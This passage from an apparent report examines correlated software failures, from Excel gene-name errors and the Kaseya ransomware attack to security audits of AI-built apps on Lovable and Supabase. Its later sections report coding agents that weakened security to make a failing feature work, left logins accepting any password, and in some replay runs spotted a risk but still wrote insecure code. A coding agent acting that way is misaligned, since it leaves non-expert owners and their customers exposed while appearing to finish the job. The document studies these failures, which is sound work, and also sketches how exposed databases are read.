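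Twelve years later, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) measured how common these errors were. The team used software to screen 35,175 supplementary Excel files from papers published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015, and found gene lists in the files of 3,597 papers. They then checked every suspicious file by hand and confirmed errors in 704 papers, 19.6% of those with gene lists. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else identified the gene, so readers could not recover the original name. *BMC Bioinformatics* itself had errors in 13.8% of its papers with gene lists.

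The 2016 study got a lot of attention, and some of the same researchers expected the errors to decline. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, checked papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had gene lists, or 30.9%. This rate is about half higher than the 2016 study's, but the two are not directly comparable because the new study covered many more journals and its software also recognised the five-digit numbers that spreadsheets use to store dates internally. The yearly figures within the new study are a better comparison. The share of affected papers stayed between 28% and 33%, with no lasting fall after the publicity.

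Unlike a $300 review of the groomer's booking system, checking for converted gene names takes less than a minute, because sorting the column moves them to the top. The errors were not missed because checking was hard, but a scientist has to know that there is something to look for. *The importance of being the HGNC*, an account by the committee that names human genes, reports that many people worked with very long gene lists and did not know that Excel was changing some of the names. The papers also went through editors and reviewers, yet Ziemann and colleagues found some files with converted names in the first few lines.

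The same default caused the same error in thousands of papers, a clear example of correlated failure. Because the cause was shared, a change in one place could also help everyone. In 2020, the naming committee began replacing the symbols that Excel mistook for dates. It eventually changed 27 of them, including MARCH1, which became MARCHF1. The new symbols protect even biologists who have never heard of the problem, but the whole field has to learn new names to accommodate a spreadsheet program.

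Renaming did not solve everything, as old lists were still in use. Abeysooriya and colleagues counted 1,544 gene names that Excel would convert, across 104 groups of organisms. Excel also recognises month names in other languages when set to them, and one paper's TAMM41 seems to have become "Jan-41" because January in Finnish is *tammikuu*. *Gene Updater*, which describes a repair tool, found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene symbols that journals published in June 2022. The sample is small, but it shows no sign of a quick improvement.

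Microsoft acted later and more cautiously. *Control data conversions in Excel* (Fifadra, 2022) announced a setting that lets users turn off certain conversions. Microsoft's forum notice of the same title added that "we aren't changing Excel defaults." In October 2023 the company released a fuller version for Windows and Mac, which Gizmodo's *Microsoft fixes Excel feature that forced scientists to rename human genes* (2023) presented as the long-awaited fix. *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* (Fifadra, 2023) lists dates among the conversions users can turn off, but notes that the setting has no effect while a macro (a small program inside a workbook) is running. Several commenters on that announcement said Excel still changed their data with every box unticked.

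Even if the setting works perfectly, Excel still converts data by default, as Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* confirms. Biologists have to know about the problem before they would look for the setting, so it has the same weakness as the warnings. The error counts above stop in 2022, so we can't use them to judge whether the 2023 version helped. A safer default was technically possible. When Abeysooriya and colleagues tested four spreadsheet programs, Excel and Google Sheets turned gene names into dates, while the free programs LibreOffice and Gnumeric did not. Google Sheets had left the names alone in the 2016 study, so users may not be able to rely on a program to keep a safe default.

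It is less clear how much harm the errors did. Some scientists argue that they rarely affect a paper's conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues reply that the errors are a symptom of relying on spreadsheets for large files, where other silent errors are just as hard to find.

### The missing COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020 a spreadsheet failure in England had more serious consequences. Laboratories sent positive COVID-19 tests to Public Health England, the government agency that counted cases and passed them to contact tracers. The agency's system used an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows, and it failed to transfer cases beyond that limit. As a result, it missed 15,841 cases that it should have reported between 25 September and 2 October. In *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, the health secretary, Hancock, told Parliament that everyone who tested positive had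 received their result on time, but that the contact tracers had not. The agency then split the data across smaller spreadsheets. The testing and tracing system reportedly had a budget of about £12 billion, so a lack of money does not explain the choice of file format.

Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, used the accident to estimate the effect of contact tracing. Some areas had more of the missing cases than others, apparently by chance, so Fetzer and Graeber compared how the epidemic developed across 315 districts. They attribute between 126,836 and 185,188 extra infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 deaths to the delay. They advise against taking these numbers at face value, because infections cross district borders and do not grow linearly. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of the country's pandemic measures,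 rates the evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive overall. The number of missing cases is therefore much more certain than the number of deaths.

### What carries over to AI-made automations

The groomer's test booking resembles a habit of spreadsheet builders, who look over their results to see if they seem reasonable. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure," after a popular but useless treatment for colds. Builders who find a few errors feel they have been thorough, and those who find none assume there are none. Panko still recommends the habit because it takes almost no effort, but not as the only check.

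A spreadsheet's owner can at least inspect its logic by clicking on a cell to see the formula, which the owner often wrote and can explain. Powell and colleagues relied on this when the developers helped them narrow 381 suspected errors to 117 actual ones. The groomer cannot inspect the booking system's code this way, even if the AI offers to explain it. This difference is important but limited, since people who could read every formula still missed about 40% of the errors.

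AI may well make fewer errors of some kinds. In one of Panko's experiments, 45% of the errors were faulty logic, 23% were slips such as pointing to the wrong cell, and 31% were omissions, where the builder left out something the task required. A capable AI should avoid most slips and probably much faulty logic. Omissions are harder to avoid because they can begin with the owner's request. A groomer who never thinks about who else could open the customer list may not ask for a login, so the AI has to raise the question itself. Panko warns that inspectors are especially bad at noticing omissions.

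The finding that most surviving errors are harmless may not carry over as well to automations, because it depends on people looking at the results and correcting the errors that matter. Most spreadsheets produce figures for somebody to read, whereas an automation often acts without anyone reading anything first. This makes it more like the English case files, which passed from one computer system to another for eight days before anyone noticed the gap.

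## Small firms without IT staff

Most businesses are too small to have accountants or an IT department, unlike the organisations in most spreadsheet studies. Of UK businesses with employees, 81% are micro businesses (one to nine employees) and another 16% are small businesses (10 to 49). Many of these firms already rely on computer systems that nobody there fully understands, so their security record is a rough guide to how owners will manage their own automations.

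The most representative figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual survey that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs with the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, interviewers questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses, mostly by telephone. More than half (1,154) were micro businesses.

### Who looks after security

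The interviewers asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security. In micro businesses, only 3% of these people had an IT job. More often they were the chief executive (22%), another senior manager (18%) or the owner (16%). In small businesses, they were most often office managers (26%).

| | Micro (1–9 employees) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
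| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Assessed their cyber security risks | about 27% | 41% | 62% | 72% |
| Trained staff in cyber security | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Pay an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Reviewed the risks from their direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

DSIT gives no separate figure for risk assessments in micro businesses. The 27% is an estimate based on the overall figure of 30% and the share of businesses in each size group. The share of small businesses that assessed their risks fell from 48% to 41% in a year.

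Many small firms pay for help, and the share of micro businesses with an outside provider rose from 39% to 44% in a year. Most of the rest have to rely on whoever is available. One proprietor asked family for advice because "all the grandkids are sort of into it," but they went into more depth than the proprietor could follow.

Firms can also manage without expertise by buying software from a well-known company. When DSIT asked businesses how much security matters in choosing software, 38% said it was not a major concern because they buy from established companies. This is sensible for people who cannot inspect the product, since an established supplier has a reputation to protect and thousands of other customers who might notice a fault. It doesn't work for the groomer's booking system, because although the platform may be well known, the app was new that Sunday and has no other users.

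### What the survey can and cannot count

The survey counts a fraudulent email as a breach or attack even if somebody deleted it. Such phishing messages reached 38% of all businesses, and half of the businesses that noticed any incident noticed only phishing. Only 19% of affected businesses, or about 8% of all businesses, suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost access to files. Just 1% reported that an outsider had got into their files or networks without permission.

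Small firms may report fewer incidents than large ones because criminals are less interested in them, or because small firms detect fewer of the incidents they have. DSIT warns that the survey probably underestimates the true number of incidents, since businesses can only report what they have detected. An exposed customer list is especially easy to miss, because copying it leaves the original in place and doesn't disrupt the booking system.

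Most incidents also cost little. Among micro and small businesses that noticed an incident, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, three-quarters put it at £190 or less, and 5% put it at £4,000 or more. In a typical group of 100 such firms, the 75 with the smallest losses would lose at most £4,750 in total, while the five with the largest would lose at least £20,000. When an incident had a bad outcome, the median cost was £560, and one firm in ten lost £10,000 or more.

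So a few firms account for most of the losses, and a survey of this size will include hardly any of them. DSIT has therefore stopped publishing the average cost, which a handful of answers could change. Without a reliable average, nobody can multiply it by the number of firms to estimate the total harm. The figures for incidents with a bad outcome come from only 122 micro and small businesses. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) found the statistics clear and insightful but asked DSIT to state their uncertainty more plainly.

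The costs in the survey are also the firms' own estimates, and many firms do not track such costs. The estimates cover the money, staff time and custom that the business lost, but not losses to third parties, such as customers defrauded by criminals using a stolen customer list.

The survey also leaves out sole traders, so it would not include the groomer unless the shop employed somebody.

### Cases that reach an investigator

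The telecoms company Verizon bases its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* on case records from almost a hundred organisations, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers, rather than on a random sample of firms. The report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised person obtained data, so an ignored phishing email does not qualify.

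Of these breaches, 7,152 were at small and medium-sized organisations. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 26% of cases, stolen passwords in 13% and phishing messages in 9%. Phishing is much less prominent than in the UK survey, mainly because the survey counts attempts and Verizon counts successful attacks.

Verizon also counts any organisation with fewer than 1,000 employees as "small". A firm with 900 staff counts as large in the UK survey and almost certainly has an IT department. Verizon's figures therefore combine corner shops with companies a hundred times their size, and the shops are probably rarer in the data because few can afford a forensic investigation.

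Among ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew, 96% were small or medium-sized by this definition. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers demand payment to unlock them.) This percentage does not support Verizon's conclusion that ransomware affects small organisations disproportionately, because at least 97% of UK employers would also count as small. Criminals choosing among them at random would produce about the same result. In the UK survey, ransomware had targeted 7% of large businesses and 1% of businesses overall. It seems that most victims are small because most businesses are, and that a small firm is less likely to be attacked than a large one.

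Verizon's figures for small organisations also include oddly few breaches caused by mistakes, and this oddity matters more for automations than the previous one. Across the whole dataset, mistakes such as sending data to the wrong person or putting a database online without access controls caused about 8% of breaches. At that rate, they would account for about 550 of the 7,152 small-organisation breaches. Yet Verizon attributes 100% of those breaches to outside attackers, so even allowing for rounding, at most about 35 could have come from mistakes.

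These mistakes almost never appear in the data for small firms, probably because they do not reach the organisations that supply the data or are reported without the firm's size. Verizon explains that security researchers are usually the ones who discover databases without access controls, and that they try to alert the owner if they can identify them. Identifying the owner is presumably harder when it is a dog groomer than when it is a bank. Verizon calls its sample a convenience sample and acknowledges that it may over-represent ransomware, which victims almost always notice.

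### One tool, 1,500 businesses

Firms that outsource their IT often hire a managed service provider, a company that looks after many clients' computers remotely. The provider has the skill the owner lacks, and a contract obliges it to use that skill. Some of the small organisations DSIT interviewed valued having someone on duty outside working hours, and one provider searched its client's systems for weaknesses and fixed them.

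These providers also depend on suppliers such as Kaseya. According to Security Magazine, Kaseya's program VSA lets IT staff install updates, manage backups and antivirus software, and repair computers remotely. VSA needs extensive control over every machine it manages to do this, and criminals exploited that control in July 2021.

Some of Kaseya's customers ran VSA on their own servers, which they could reach over the internet. *Kaseya VSA supply chain ransomware attack* (Merry, 2021) reports that the attackers appear to have used a zero-day flaw in the program, one that had no fix yet. Installing every update on time would not have protected these customers. *Large-scale ransomware attack via managed service providers likely to have significant impact* (Mishcon de Reya, 2021) describes the flaw as already documented, though still unpatched.

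Once the attackers controlled a provider's VSA server, they could use it to put ransomware on the computers of that provider's clients. The clients were vulnerable because they had let a professional manage their machines, even if they had never opened a malicious attachment or chosen a weak password.

The attack began on Friday 2 July, at the start of the US Independence Day weekend. Kaseya (2021) reports that people inside and outside the company raised the alarm at about 2 p.m. and that the company shut down access to the software within an hour. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from the US government's cyber security agency, adds that Kaseya turned off its own hosted version as a precaution and advised customers to switch off their servers too. Kaseya began restoring service on 11 July, so even providers the attackers had never reached went without the tool for more than a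 week.

Kaseya first estimated that the ransomware had hit about 50 of its 35,000 customers, according to ITPro's *Up to 1,500 organizations compromised in Kaseya ransomware attack*, and later said fewer than 60. Gately (2021), in *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'*, reports that about 35 of the first 50 were managed service providers, and that Kaseya's providers serve local businesses with fewer than 30 employees. The ransomware reached up to 1,500 businesses through these providers, or roughly 40 per provider.

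These are Kaseya's own estimates, and the company had reasons to keep them low. The attackers, who had reasons to exaggerate, claimed to have infected more than a million systems. Kaseya counted businesses and the attackers counted devices, so both claims could be true only if the businesses had an average of almost 700 infected devices each. That seems far too many for firms with fewer than 30 employees.

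The ransom demands started at around $45,000 for small businesses and rose to $5 million for larger organisations, according to Anderson in *Kaseya Supply Chain Attack on MSPs Sees REvil Ransomware Delivered to Several*. The attackers also offered a single key to unlock every victim's files for $70 million, close to what they would have collected from 1,500 small businesses at $45,000 each. Even the smallest demand was many times £4,000, and only one in twenty affected small UK firms has costs that high in an ordinary year.

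### What outsourcing changed

The 1,500 businesses hit by the attack may still have been right to hire a provider. Suppose 40 small firms manage their own computers, and each has a 3% chance of a serious incident in a year. On average, they will have 1.2 incidents a year between them. If a provider lowers each firm's chance to 1%, but there is also a 0.5% chance each year that someone breaks into the provider and reaches all 40 clients, the average falls to 0.6 (0.4 separate incidents and 0.2 through the provider). Hiring the provider halves the expected number of incidents, but it also creates a small chance that all 40 firms fail on the same day.

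When all 40 of a provider's clients need help on the same day, each competes with the other 39 for the provider's attention, and the provider may have lost its main tool for helping them. If many providers share a tool like VSA, they may also fail at the same time.

The probabilities in this example are invented, and real ones cannot be estimated from the UK survey. Medium-sized businesses are the most likely to pay an outside provider, and they report far more incidents than small businesses, but they are also bigger targets and probably notice more of the incidents they have. To measure the effect of outsourcing, researchers would have to compare similar firms with and without a provider.

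Owners could hardly have discovered the shared risk. A dentist might ask the provider about its security, but Kaseya was the provider's supplier, and only 5% of micro businesses review risks that far down their supply chain. The dentist would also have needed to know that VSA contained a flaw that had no fix. This kind of dependence is common. A third party, such as a supplier of software or services, played a part in 55% of the small-organisation breaches Verizon studied and in 48% of breaches across organisations of all sizes, a share that had risen 60% in a year.

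Owners who build automations on an AI platform also share a supplier, but that supplier does less for them. The managed service provider knew its clients' systems and had agreed to look after them. A platform may run the groomer's app without anyone there knowing what the app is for. In both arrangements, though, one company can act for all its customers at once. Kaseya says its quick shutdown saved thousands of businesses, and although it is not a neutral judge, no individual dentist could have done the same.

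### AI use in the smallest firms

In its latest survey, DSIT asked businesses for the first time about their use of AI. It found that 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them, and another 6% were actively considering it. Adoption was 39% among medium-sized businesses and 45% among large ones. DSIT does not report the smallest firms separately, but micro and small businesses make up so much of the total that about 20% of them, taken together, must have adopted AI.

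Almost half of businesses (45%) said AI was not relevant to them. Among those using or considering it, 24% had security practices to manage its risks and 31% had no plans to adopt any. One small firm's representative wanted AI to have something like an accountant's qualification "before I'd even let it go anywhere near our spreadsheets." Few spreadsheets are made by people with such a qualification, so this standard is demanding.

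The share of small firms that use AI is probably higher than the interviews found, because they ended in December 2025 and some respondents may not have known that their colleagues were using it. Verizon reports that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users do so through non-company accounts. These figures come from organisations that monitor their devices, which a five-person shop is unlikely to do, so they reflect large employers better than small ones.

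On the other hand, a firm can adopt AI without automating anything. An owner who asks a chatbot to improve an email has adopted an AI tool, and so has one whose AI agent sends invoices every Friday. A fifth is therefore probably too low an estimate for AI use of any kind and too high for automations.

### How the groomer's leak would be recorded

Neither the UK survey nor Verizon's report yet records AI-made automations as a cause of incidents. The UK survey lists types of attack, such as phishing and ransomware, and two kinds of unauthorised access. Verizon sorts incidents into seven categories, including hacking, malware and error. AI appears in Verizon's report mainly as a tool for attackers and as a place where employees paste confidential data. Verizon classes a database put online without access controls as a misconfiguration, whether a professional, an amateur or an AI set it up.

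Suppose a stranger copies the groomer's customer list without the groomer noticing. If the shop employed an assistant and DSIT's interviewers happened to call, the groomer would report in good faith that there had been no breach.

Even if a customer complained and the groomer traced the leak, the survey would record it only as unauthorised access by an outsider. The groomer might not tell anyone else. Of the UK businesses that noticed an incident, 40% reported the most disruptive one to somebody outside the firm, and one in ten of those that did not report it did not know whom to tell. The leak would appear in Verizon's data only if one of the organisations that supply the records learned of it, which is unlikely for a shop with 900 customers.

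We therefore can't tell from the lack of recorded cases whether such leaks are rare or common. Most of what we know about data exposed by AI-built apps comes from researchers and journalists who went looking for it.

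## Apps built by people who cannot read the code

An app can work perfectly for its owner and still let strangers read its whole database. Researchers keep finding this fault in AI-built apps, and it usually comes from how the apps fetch data.

### How a stranger could read the customer list

Suppose the groomer built the booking system on Lovable and it keeps its data in Supabase, the database service that Lovable apps use most often. In an older design, the web page would send its requests to a server, and code on that server would determine what to fetch from the database. Many AI-built apps do without the server:

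1. When a customer opens the booking page, the browser downloads the app's code, which includes the address of the database and a key.
2. The browser uses the key to send requests straight to the database, for example for the customer's next appointment.
3. The database applies its row-level access rules, which set out who may read or change each row of a table, and returns whatever the rules allow.

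Every visitor's browser receives the same key, so the key is public by design. Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a security scanner, explains that safety therefore depends on correct rules. The groomer's customer table needs a rule that lets customers read only their own row and lets the groomer read them all.

If the table has no rule, a request for all 900 rows returns all 900. A rule can also be too broad. "Any logged-in user may read this table" lets in any stranger who can create an account, which takes less than a minute. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes Lovable projects whose rules did not match what the business needed, and adds that attackers could write data to some of them as well as read it. With write access to the groomer's table, a stranger could cancel every appointment on Saturday.

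The app looks right either way, because the booking page requests and displays only one customer's row. The other 899 appear only if somebody changes the request, which they can do with the developer tools in an ordinary browser. The groomer's tests all go through the booking page, so they would all pass. Supabase has since changed what new tables expose by default, but existing tables keep the access they had.

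### An audit of 200 apps

The most thorough study of such faults is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* by Deng, Fan and Meng (2026). They searched GitHub, a site where people store and share code, for traces of two AI tools, Lovable and Anthropic's Claude Code, and found 74,800 projects. They removed tiny projects, enormous ones, tutorials and anything without a proper description, which left 38,078. Of these, they kept the 9,041 projects in which AI had made the first version, at least 90% of the later changes and at least 90% of the lines of code. Web apps made up 96% of this final set.

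The median project had 8,254 lines of code and took just over eight days from the first recorded change to the last. That is a lot of code to read, even for an owner who knows how.

Of the 8,695 web apps, 984 were online, and Deng and colleagues picked 200 of these at random. Two AI agents each audited every app under two different sets of security instructions, producing four reports per app. The reports listed 11,150 suspected vulnerabilities, which fell to 2,125 after the researchers merged duplicates and dropped any that AI had not introduced. Another AI agent traced whether an attacker could exploit each one and tried a harmless probe on the live app, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then separately checked every remaining case against the code and the website, and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

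Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one of these vulnerabilities, and the median affected app had six. The researchers rated about two-thirds of them high or critical. Broken access control, which lets people see or do things they should not, was the largest group, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the apps. This group includes missing row-level rules and similar mistakes in other kinds of code. One healthcare provider's app exposed a large amount of customer information, and a different flaw gave attackers full control of its server.

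The audit probably did not miss much. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the apps without seeing the reports and found nothing new. The method also found 95.7% of the known faults in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure app that people use for practice.

The 91% is hard to interpret because the study has no comparison group of apps written by people. OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks software security, reports broken access control in only 3.7% of applications, but Deng and colleagues warn that OWASP's data and methods are too different for a direct comparison. Professionals also make this kind of mistake. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase* describes one in Supabase's own code, where the server did not check that a project belonged to the organisation named in the request. A member of two organisations could therefore apply the looser data-sharing settings of one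 to the other's project.

People who build open-source projects also differ from shop owners. They chose to publish their code, wrote a description of it and, in some cases, used a command-line tool. They probably know more about software than the groomer does, which suggests that the groomer's app would be worse. But publishing code adds risks, because people sometimes publish passwords with it. The groomer's app might also be simpler. The 15 smallest apps in the audit had about two vulnerabilities each, while the 24 largest had about twelve each, although the smallest had more per thousand lines of code.

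### Where the faults came from

Deng and colleagues read the code and its history to work out how each vulnerability arose, then sorted the causes into eight "failure modes".

| Failure mode | An example from the audit | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules: the request never mentioned a protection that the app needed | A page displayed outside data without making it safe first | 658 (55.5%) |
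| Demo-oriented design: the AI built something fit only for a demonstration | Login credentials stored in the browser in a code anyone can reverse | 174 (14.7%) |
| Incomplete change propagation: the AI added a protection in one place only | A new key check that left 11 older functions open | 110 (9.3%) |
| Function-fix side effects: the AI fixed an error by weakening security | A way around a failing login, with the password written in the code | 100 (8.4%) |
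| User-dependent security: the AI left a necessary step to the user | Database backups that the user published with the code | 72 (6.1%) |
| Forgotten obligations: the AI put off a task and never returned to it | A login that accepted any password | 50 (4.2%) |
| Hallucination: the AI relied on something that does not exist | A call to an invented encryption function | 13 (1.1%) |
| Insecure instructions: the user asked for something unsafe | A secret key "protected" by shifting its letters along the alphabet | 9 (0.8%) |

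Panko found that people who inspect spreadsheets are worst at noticing omissions, and the most common failure in these apps is also an omission. The owner never asked for the protection, the AI did not add it, and nothing on the screen looked different without it. For example, the login that accepted any password would seem to work to an owner who tested it with the correct one.

The figure in the last row is almost certainly too low. The researchers could count an unsafe instruction only if someone had left it in the project's files, and most people type their instructions into a chat they never publish.

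### What scans of live apps found

Auditing code takes a lot of work, so most other researchers scan live websites from outside. Crissy Field, a Hamburg security firm that worked with the newspaper Handelsblatt, ran the largest scan of Lovable apps. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the firm found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to the browser on the first visit, before anyone had logged in, and 7,403 of those sent records containing email addresses.

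Sending records without a login is often harmless. The groomer's database may well hold prices and opening hours, which every visitor should see. Crissy Field says that its count of 7,403 sites, 30% of those that sent records, is not a confirmed leak rate, because some of the addresses were public contact details or test data. It also says that Common Crawl is not a representative sample of Lovable apps. The firm sells security audits, so it benefits when people worry about leaks.

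Some of the exposed data was plainly private. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages, and other apps exposed over 1,000 records with passport numbers, as well as contracts, invoices and payment data. The researchers used the public key to make some further requests but did not download whole databases, so the full extent may be larger. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that they also left out Lovable's own database, which it has offered since late 2025.

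Crissy Field used an automatic classifier to pick out the apps with sensitive data. Ganglani reports that it flagged roughly 4,000 apps, or 15.9% of all Lovable apps that use Supabase, but 15.9% of those 34,545 apps is about 5,500. The two numbers agree only if the percentage refers to the 24,664 apps that sent records without a login, which gives about 3,900. In that case, the classifier flagged about 11% of the Supabase apps. Escape's *Methodology* also gives a figure of about 4,000, but that is the total number of Lovable apps in a different firm's scan.

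Other scans have produced very different rates. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that a check of the homepages of 1,645 Lovable projects found 170 projects that exposed data. Symbiotic Security's *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps* applied 80 security rules to sites that use Supabase, more than half of them found through search engines. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* summarises a study by the security firm UpGuard, which used each site's public key to request a table called "users". That method could miss the groomer's table if it is called "customers".

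| Who looked | At what | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, 2025 | 1,645 Lovable projects | Exposed data | 10% |
| UpGuard, 2026 | About 300,000 websites using Supabase | A table that anyone could read | 5% |
| UpGuard, 2026 | The same | Such a table with personal data | 3% |
| Crissy Field, 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Records with email addresses, sent without a login | 21% |
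| Symbiotic Security, 2026 | 1,072 sites using Supabase | Any flaw | 98% |
| Symbiotic Security, 2026 | The same | A critical flaw | 16% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | 200 open-source apps | Any exploitable vulnerability | 91% |

Palmer's 10% in 2025 and Crissy Field's figures in 2026 don't establish a trend, because Palmer checked Lovable projects in general, while Crissy Field examined only those that used Supabase and counted addresses that may have been public. The 7,403 sites are 30% of the 24,664 that sent records, which looks like a steep rise since 2025, but less than 5% of all 159,041 projects, which looks like a fall. The firm never examined most of those projects.

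The low percentages still involve a lot of people. UpGuard's 3% is 9,104 databases with personal data. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard blames apps made by AI coding agents, though the scan also covered sites made by professional developers, who use Supabase too.

### Who is supposed to notice

Palmer's finding is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the copy of the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The entry also notes that Lovable disputes the finding on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. According to Cornelißen, Lovable's documentation likewise requires users to make sure their app meets the security requirements of its purpose.

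Lovable has a reasonable argument for this. The price list and the customer list are both tables, and a platform cannot always tell from the outside which should be public, though the groomer can. When Handelsblatt confronted Lovable, the company also called the problem industry-wide. The evidence partly supports that claim, since Deng and colleagues found similarly high vulnerability rates in the Lovable and Claude Code apps.

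The groomer could say who should see the customer list but has no way to check whether the database enforces that rule. Supabase, in a customer story about Lovable, says that people who build with it "never ask for a database." They describe an idea, and Lovable works out what the app needs and creates the tables. So the groomer has accepted responsibility for the rules on a table that Lovable designed, and may not know that the table exists.

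Deng and colleagues call this a mismatch between responsibility and capability, and their counts allow a rough test of it. Only 81 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities (7%) came from an unsafe instruction or a step the AI had left to the user. The true share is higher, because most instructions were not on record. Blaming owners for the 658 hidden rules as well would mean expecting them to know, as a professional would, which missing protections to ask for.

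Some researchers want the platform to take more responsibility. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* describes an app for setting exams and managing grades that exposed data on more than 18,000 users in early 2026. Its access check was reportedly reversed, so it blocked legitimate users and admitted strangers, who could change grades and delete accounts. Khan, the researcher who found the flaw, said that Lovable had closed the report without acting, and argued that the company should take responsibility for apps it generates and promotes. The account gives little detail, and it is odd that nobody noticed legitimate users being locked out. Data-protection law may also place duties on the app's owner, whatever Lovable's terms say.

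When an owner publishes an app, Lovable first runs an automatic "quick scan" for missing access rules and other problems. A more thorough "deep scan" runs only if the owner starts it from the security page, and Lovable says that neither scan guarantees complete security. The automatic scan seems well placed because it doesn't depend on the owner knowing there is anything to check. The deep scan, like Excel's setting for date conversion, helps only people who already know about the problem.

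It is unclear why so many apps expose data despite the quick scan. Some owners may have published before the scan existed or ignored its warnings. A check for missing rules could also pass a table whose rule lets everyone in. Crissy Field could probably explain more, but it has withheld the exact faults to avoid helping attackers. In September 2026, Lovable announced that it had bought Sutro, whose founder and engineers will work on making software understandable to the people who build it. If an app could show the groomer a plain-language warning that anyone on the internet can read the customer list, the groomer would know what to do.

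### Whether better models solve the problem

Deng and colleagues tested the common expectation that this problem will disappear as AI improves. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state just before the mistake, and asked an AI agent to do the same task again. In the baseline, the agent used GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and a short prompt like one a beginner might write. They then changed one thing at a time and ran each version three times on each task, for 210 runs per version and 1,680 in total.

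| What the researchers changed | Runs in which the old vulnerability came back |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.7% |
| Added that the code should be "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Gave the agent a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% |
| Used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 39.5% |
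| Wrote a detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

Switching from the weak model to the middle one helped a good deal, but switching from the middle one to the strongest made no difference. Adding a few words about production to the prompt helped more than either change of model. The groomer could easily add those words, although few owners would guess that they matter. The detailed technical prompt made things much worse, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less judgement. An owner who copies an expert's prompt from the internet may therefore get a less secure app than one who just asks for a booking system. Asking for tidy code or a review had small effects that could be due to chance.

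No version removed every vulnerability. The risk adds up across an app as it does across the cells of a spreadsheet. If an app has six places where an agent could repeat an old mistake, each with an independent 25.7% chance, 83% of such apps would have at least one fault. At 11.0%, half still would. These figures count only old mistakes, since the researchers did not measure whether the agents made new ones.

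In 90 of the 434 runs where a vulnerability came back, the agent explicitly identified the risk but still produced the insecure code, often with a warning or comment beside it. A professional who reads such a comment can act on it, but the groomer will probably never open the file.

There are some reasons for optimism about these results. In about three-quarters of the baseline runs, the agent avoided a mistake that an earlier agent had made. This is partly luck, because the researchers chose tasks that had gone wrong the first time and agents are inconsistent, but it may also reflect some progress. Three identical attempts did not all have the same result in 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and version. The researchers also never combined the two best measures, which might work better together. GPT-5.6 is also no longer the newest generation. Lovable adopted Claude Opus 5.5, a more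 recent model, on 22 September 2026, so most of the apps in Crissy Field's data are older than the model that Lovable's users have now.

AI also seems better at finding these faults than at avoiding them. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found the missing check in Supabase's code, which professional developers had overlooked. In the audit of 200 apps, AI agents found the vulnerabilities, and when the last agent judged one exploitable, the human reviewers agreed 92% of the time. The models that searched for the vulnerabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, are older than those in the replay test.

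The instructions probably explain why these audits worked better than asking an agent to review its own changes, which had only a weak effect. "Review your changes" does not mention security, and an agent that has just finished a feature may only check that the feature works. The auditors had detailed security guidance, read the whole project and worked independently of one another. Catalini and colleagues expect a builder and a checker of the same design to share blind spots, but here a Claude model helped find many faults in apps that Claude Code had written. The people who reviewed 20 apps without seeing the AI's findings also found no large blind spot.

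Such a review need not be expensive. The audit used 2.85 billion tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies charge) and 128 hours of computing, or about 14 million tokens and just under 40 minutes per app. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the tokens for each app would cost about $14, far closer to the invented $10 AI review than to the freelancer's $300. Somebody also has to sort real faults from false alarms, as only 56% of the 2,125 suspected vulnerabilities were real. An AI agent did most of this sorting too, discarding 838 before people checked the remaining 1,287.

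Better models may well remove the need for a human to review most small apps. But the evidence favours a separate check over trusting a stronger model to write safe code, and the platform could run that check on every app.

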